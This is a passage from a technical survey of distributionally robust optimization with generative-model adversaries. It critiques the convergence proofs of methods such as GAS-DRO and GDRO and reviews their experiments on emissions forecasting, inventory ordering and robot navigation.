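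The theory does not cover PGD, because projection makes the adversary's output non-differentiable at some points. The MNIST experiment therefore used ten steps of gradient ascent without a cap on the perturbation size, so its results are hard to compare with those for a fixed $\rho$. Training with the total gradient produced more robust networks than training with its first term alone.

As in other adversarial training, descent on $g$ can succeed by making this particular adversary fail. Fiez and colleagues also tested their networks against gradient ascent with different step sizes and step counts, and against attacks using the Adam optimizer, and the advantage remained. This makes it less likely that training had only disabled one attack, but all of these attacks follow gradients, so an exact verifier would be a better check.

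## Worst-case distributions produced by generative models

In DRO, the adversary chooses a whole distribution of data, so the method suits problems where conditions shift after training, as when a forecasting model trained on one region's power grid is used on another's. Choosing which distributions to allow is hard. The usual limit on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence lets the adversary reweight the training data but not add new data. A limit on transport distance allows new data, but much of it may look nothing like real data.

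Some recent methods use a generative model as the adversary. They start with a generator trained on real data, which already produces realistic new samples, and adjust its weights to raise the loss, within a limit that keeps its samples close to the data.

### A generator as the adversary

Let $\theta$ be the generator's weights, $P_\theta$ the distribution of its samples, and $f(x,z)$ the loss of model $x$ on a sample $z$. For a fixed model, the inner problem is

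$$\max_\theta F(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\theta) \le r, \qquad F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_\theta} f(x,z),$$

where $J$ measures how poorly the generator fits the real data and $r$ is the adversary's budget. Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, proposed this for diffusion models, which turn random noise into a sample through a long series of denoising steps. For these models, $J$ is the ordinary training loss, the squared error in predicting the noise added to real data. The 2026 version by Wen and Yang, called GAS-DRO, also covers variational autoencoders, which decode each sample from a short random code.

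A small $J$ limits the KL divergence from the data distribution to $P_\theta$, up to constants that do not depend on $\theta$. This divergence is infinite if the generator never produces some kinds of real data, but it can stay small when the generator adds new kinds. The limit is loose, because a generator that reproduces the data 90% of the time and outputs anything the other 10% has a divergence of at most $\log(1/0.9)$, or 0.105, though $J$ may be much larger.

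The average loss is linear in the distribution, so an adversary who could set every probability directly would face a concave problem under this KL limit. The problem need not be concave in a generator's weights. For example, a generator with a single weight $\theta$ that always outputs the point $\theta$ has $F(\theta) = f(x,\theta)$, so $F$ has every spurious maximum of the original loss. Richer generators have more ways around such maxima, but linearity in the distribution alone does not guarantee that gradient ascent finds a way around them.

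### The inner loop

Gradient ascent cannot easily enforce $J(\theta) \le r$, because there is no simple way to project a generator's weights onto the allowed set. Both versions of the method therefore use the Lagrangian

$$\mathcal L(\theta,\lambda) = F(\theta) + \lambda\,\bigl(r - J(\theta)\bigr),$$

where the multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is the price of departing from the data. Each of $K$ inner iterations first runs ascent on $\theta$ with $\lambda_k$ fixed, which gives $\theta_k$, and then updates the multiplier:

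$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl\{0,\; \lambda_k - \eta\,(r - J(\theta_k))\bigr\}.$$

The penalty weight rises when the generator exceeds its budget and falls when the generator stays under it. Penalty-based DRO instead fixes this weight in advance.

The ascent step needs the gradient of an average over samples whose distribution depends on $\theta$. Wen and Yang use the policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning that makes high-loss samples more likely. Their experiments use a variant called proximal policy optimization. It draws samples from a fixed reference generator and weights each one by how much more likely the new generator is to produce it, but raising a weight above 1.4 does not increase the objective. Since a squared forecasting error is never negative, this capped objective cannot exceed 1.4 times the reference generator's average loss. The true average loss could go higher,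 but the capped objective does not reward raising it further. They also adjust only the last 15 of the diffusion model's 500 denoising steps. With these restrictions, even a perfect solution need not maximize the Lagrangian.

### A theorem with an unstated condition

Let $\theta^*$ be the best generator within the budget, $\lambda_1$ the starting multiplier, and $B$ the larger of $r$ and an upper bound on $J$. With a step size $\eta$ of order $1/\sqrt K$, the theorem of Wen and Yang states that

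$$F(\theta^*) - \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K F(\theta_k) \le \frac{B\lambda_1}{\sqrt K}.$$

The left-hand side is the average inner error. It then enters the bound for the outer problem in the same way as the max-oracle's error in the analysis by Jin and colleagues. After $T$ outer steps, each with $n$ generated samples, the average squared gradient of the smoothed value function is at most

$$4\ell\,\frac{B\lambda_1}{\sqrt K} + \frac{C_1}{\sqrt n} + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt T},$$

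where $\ell$ is the smoothness constant of $f$ in $x$, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ collect the other constants. The first term is expensive to reduce. The max-oracle example in the section on minimax theory needed an inner error of about $1.25\times10^{-6}$. With $B\lambda_1 = 1$, that takes 640 billion inner iterations for every outer step.

The theorem assumes a bounded $J$ and a suitable step size, but states no condition on the quality of the ascent. The proof, in the paper's Appendix C.2, nevertheless sets $\theta_k$ equal to the exact maximizer of the Lagrangian for the current multiplier "by equation 8", which only defines the maximization problem. The proof does not show that policy gradients, or any other ascent method, can solve this problem, and Wen and Yang cite no evidence that gradient methods reach global optima over a generator's weights.

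The 2025 proof has the same gap. In that version, Wen and Yang do say that a neural network's local minima are always close to global ones, citing a 2017 paper by Yun and colleagues. But this claim is about the outer minimization, not the generator. It is also false in general, and the inactive neuron in the section on wide networks is a counterexample.

In *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (July 2026), Zhang, Li and Jin prove the same bound for a related method, GDRO, and state the condition explicitly. GDRO limits the generator by the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed transport cost that can be estimated from samples alone. GDRO can therefore start from any pretrained generator that produces samples, even if its likelihoods are unavailable. If all outputs lie within distance $R$ of the origin, the divergence is at most $4R^2$, so $B$ is the larger of $r$ and $4R^2$.

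Before the theorem, Zhang and colleagues write that "gradient ascent need not find a global maximizer of a nonconcave Lagrangian". They therefore assume an oracle that returns a global maximizer for every multiplier $\lambda_k$, and note that if the oracle is approximate, its average error is added to the bound. They also say that the algorithm itself generally aims for an approximately stationary point. They are right to state the assumption explicitly, but it leaves finding a global maximizer, the hardest part of the inner problem, unsolved.

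### Where the square root comes from

A short derivation separates what the multiplier updates achieve from what the oracle has to supply. Let $s_k = r - J(\theta_k)$ be the unused budget, which is negative if the generator overspends. Replacing a negative multiplier by zero can only reduce its square, so

$$\lambda_{k+1}^2 \le (\lambda_k - \eta s_k)^2 = \lambda_k^2 - 2\eta\lambda_k s_k + \eta^2 s_k^2 .$$

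Summing over all $K$ iterations, dropping $\lambda_{K+1}^2$ and using $|s_k| \le B$ gives

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K \lambda_k s_k \le \frac{\lambda_1^2}{2\eta K} + \frac{\eta B^2}{2} = \frac{B\lambda_1}{\sqrt K} \qquad\text{for}\quad \eta = \frac{\lambda_1}{B\sqrt K}.$$

This is the only source of the $1/\sqrt K$, and it uses no property of the ascent step. The inequality holds for any sequence of generators with bounded $J$, even if the generator never changes. Suppose $r = 1$, $\lambda_1 = 1$, $B = 1$ and $K = 10{,}000$, and the generator stays at $J = 0$. The step size is 0.01, so the multiplier falls from 1 to 0 in 100 updates and stays there. The average of $\lambda_k s_k$ is 0.005, which is below the bound of 0.01 even though the adversary has not raised the loss.

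The ascent step matters only in the other half of the argument. Suppose $\theta_k$ comes within $\zeta_k$ of the highest possible value of the Lagrangian at $\lambda_k$. Since $\theta^*$ is within the budget,

$$F(\theta_k) + \lambda_k s_k \ge \mathcal L(\theta^*,\lambda_k) - \zeta_k \ge F(\theta^*) - \zeta_k .$$

Rearranging this and averaging over $k$ gives

$$F(\theta^*) - \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K F(\theta_k) \le \frac{B\lambda_1}{\sqrt K} + \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K \zeta_k .$$

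With an exact oracle, the last term is zero and the published theorem follows. If ascent stops at spurious maxima that are on average 0.1 below the global maximum, the bound never falls below 0.1, however many times the multiplier changes, and the outer bound cannot fall below $4\ell \times 0.1$.

The $1/\sqrt K$ rate still holds if the average oracle error falls at least that fast. Under the PL condition this would take little computation, because exact gradient ascent would reduce the oracle error at a linear rate. But the Lagrangian would have to satisfy the condition in the generator's weights at every multiplier, and none of these papers proves or assumes that.

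### When a perfect oracle misses the worst case

Even with exact maximization, the theorem does not guarantee that the generator ever produces the worst allowed distribution. Suppose a generator can produce only three distributions and the budget is $r = 1$.

| Distribution | $J$ | Average loss | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered data | 0 | 0 | $\lambda$ |
| Mild shift | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Severe shift | 2 | 2 | $2-\lambda$ |

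The mild shift is the worst distribution within the budget, but an exact maximizer never picks it, because the larger of $\lambda$ and $2-\lambda$ is always at least 1. It picks the severe shift when $\lambda$ is below 1 and the unaltered data when $\lambda$ is above 1, and the multiplier updates make it alternate between them. The average loss and the average $J$ are both about 1. The theorem holds because this loss exceeds 0.3, but half the generators are harmless and the other half use twice the budget.

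The theorem applies to a randomly chosen inner iterate. But in the experiments that Wen and Yang describe, the model trains on samples from the generator after the last inner iteration. In the example, those samples would be either the unaltered data or the severely shifted data.

The outer proof in both versions also assumes that the loss under the current generator never exceeds the worst-case loss $\Phi$. This is guaranteed only if the generator is within its budget. The severe shift is over budget and has a loss of 2, while $\Phi$ is 0.3. The papers prove only that the average budget violation shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$, and that proof also requires the exact oracle.

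Zhang and colleagues allow for overspending in their outer theorem, which covers losses that are convex in the decision $x$. The price is an extra term in the bound that no amount of computation removes. They show that an adversary within the budget can change the expected loss by at most

$$c = L\sqrt{r + \gamma},$$

where $L$ bounds how fast the loss changes with the data and $\gamma$ is a small correction for the smoothing. The leftover term is $2c$. Now consider a decision that ignores the adversary and minimizes the loss under the original generator. Its worst-case loss is at most $c$ above its ordinary loss, and its ordinary loss is at most $c$ above the best achievable worst case. It therefore also comes within $2c$ of the robust optimum, so the theorem guarantees nothing that ordinary optimization would not. The authors note that the term comes from their proof and do not claim that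 the algorithm itself has this limitation.

### Forecasting electricity emissions

Wen and Yang tested GAS-DRO on forecasts of the carbon emitted per unit of electricity. They trained a small recurrent network on 438 sequences from a California grid in 2023 and 2024. The 14 test sets came from the same grid in earlier years and from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. The table gives the average mean squared error across the test sets and the mean squared error on the worst one.

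| Training method | Average error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, no adversary | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |
| Transport-distance DRO | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
| KL reweighting | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Generated data, no adversary | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| P-DRO, a generator with a KL limit | 0.0259 | 0.0820 |
| DRAGEN, transport-distance DRO on a generator's codes | 0.0230 | 0.0681 |
| GAS-DRO with a diffusion model | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |

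GAS-DRO reduced the average error by 64% compared with ordinary training and by 40% compared with training on generated data without an adversary. The second comparison is more informative because both methods benefit from the diffusion model's samples. But according to the 2025 paper, GAS-DRO trained on 15 successive generated datasets, while the method without an adversary reused a single one, so some of the 40% reduction may come from more varied data.

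The inner loop ran only 10 iterations for each of 15 outer steps, and at $K = 10$ the factor $1/\sqrt K$ is still 0.32. The multiplier's step size was 0.01 and the budget was 0.015, so if $J$ stayed between 0 and 0.03, all 150 updates could change the multiplier by at most 0.0225. Unless the multiplier's starting value was similarly small, the method behaved much like one with a fixed penalty.

Halving the width of the diffusion network raised the average error from 0.0163 to 0.0178 and the worst from 0.0509 to 0.0608. A wider generator can represent more distributions, and overparameterization may also make it easier to optimize, but the test does not separate these two effects. Compared with the full-width diffusion network, a variational autoencoder had a slightly higher average error, 0.0168, but a lower worst error, 0.0463.

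### Ordering stock and steering a robot

Zhang and colleagues tested GDRO on two decision problems that rely on generated scenarios. In the inventory problem, a shop orders 20 products before it knows the demand, and running short costs about ten times as much per unit as ordering too much. One version uses simulated demand with rare surges, so the best policy is known, and another uses real retail sales. In the navigation problem, a robot uses SocialGAN, a pretrained generator of pedestrian paths, to plan 12 steps among pedestrians. The researchers built 200 tasks from 50 recorded scenes and counted a collision whenever the robot came within half a metre of a pedestrian's actual path.

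| Adversary | Extra cost over the best policy, rare-surge cases | Average cost, retail data | Collisions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.63 | 1,230 | 22 | 200 |
| Reweights samples (KL) | 26.63 | 1,459 | 14 | 200 |
| Moves samples freely | 18.41 | 1,213 | 34 | 142 |
| GAS-DRO | 15.89 | 1,712 | not tested | not tested |
| GDRO | 9.01 | 1,203 | 11 | 195 |

GDRO did best on both inventory measures and had the fewest collisions. The 60% reduction in extra cost lowered the total cost in those cases by only 2.5%, from 537 to 523. On the retail data, the cost fell by 2.2%. Reweighting SocialGAN's own samples led to only three more collisions than GDRO, too few to separate the two methods on that measure, but GDRO had far fewer near misses, 55 against 90.

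The navigation runs used three to five multiplier updates per outer step, with five to eight ascent steps before each update. For the riskiest tasks, the theorem's step size for the multiplier would be at most 0.75, but the experiments used 10. The generator kept its weights from one outer step to the next, which may have let gradient ascent follow a maximum as the robot's plan changed. These settings are far from the theorem's conditions, so the good results are not evidence for its convergence rate.

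### Better decisions are not evidence of better maximization

The results tables show how well the trained models and decisions did on test data, but not how high the adversary pushed the loss or how much higher it could have gone.

Test performance is a poor substitute for this measurement. In the navigation problem, the adversary that moved samples freely had the same range of budgets as GDRO and was not limited to paths a generator could produce. Its worst case was therefore at least roughly as bad, yet planning against it led to three times as many collisions. In the electricity experiments, budgets above 0.015 also made the forecasts worse, although a larger budget cannot lower the inner maximum. A weak ascent step could even improve test performance by keeping the generator close to realistic data.

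Ascent alone cannot bound the inner error from above, but for GDRO the bound $c$ gives a loose upper limit. If the adversary stays within its budget and reaches an average loss of $F(\hat\theta)$, its inner error is at most $F_0 + c - F(\hat\theta)$, where $F_0$ is the average loss under the original generator. For the retail problem, the published costs and budgets give a $c$ of about 550 to 775, against an average cost of about 1,200. That would limit the inner error, but too loosely to certify an accurate maximum.

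### Moving the samples before training the generator

The method of Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, separates the search for harmful data from the training of the generator. Gradient ascent moves each sample $z$ to a new position $v$ to increase

$$f(x,v) - \frac{1}{2\gamma}\|v-z\|^2 ,$$

where $\gamma$ now sets how cheap it is to move. A neural network learns to reproduce these moves by regression, so that it can also transform data it has not seen. The regression has known targets, which makes it much closer to the problems covered by the theory of wide networks than direct ascent on a generator's weights.

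As in the penalty method of Sinha and colleagues, ascent is guaranteed to find the best position only if the penalty on moving, here $1/\gamma$, exceeds the curvature of the loss. Cheng and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges in $O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ iterations under several sets of assumptions, including strong concavity or a PL condition for the inner problem. They describe what it finds at large $\gamma$ as a local solution, a stationary point of the min-max problem.
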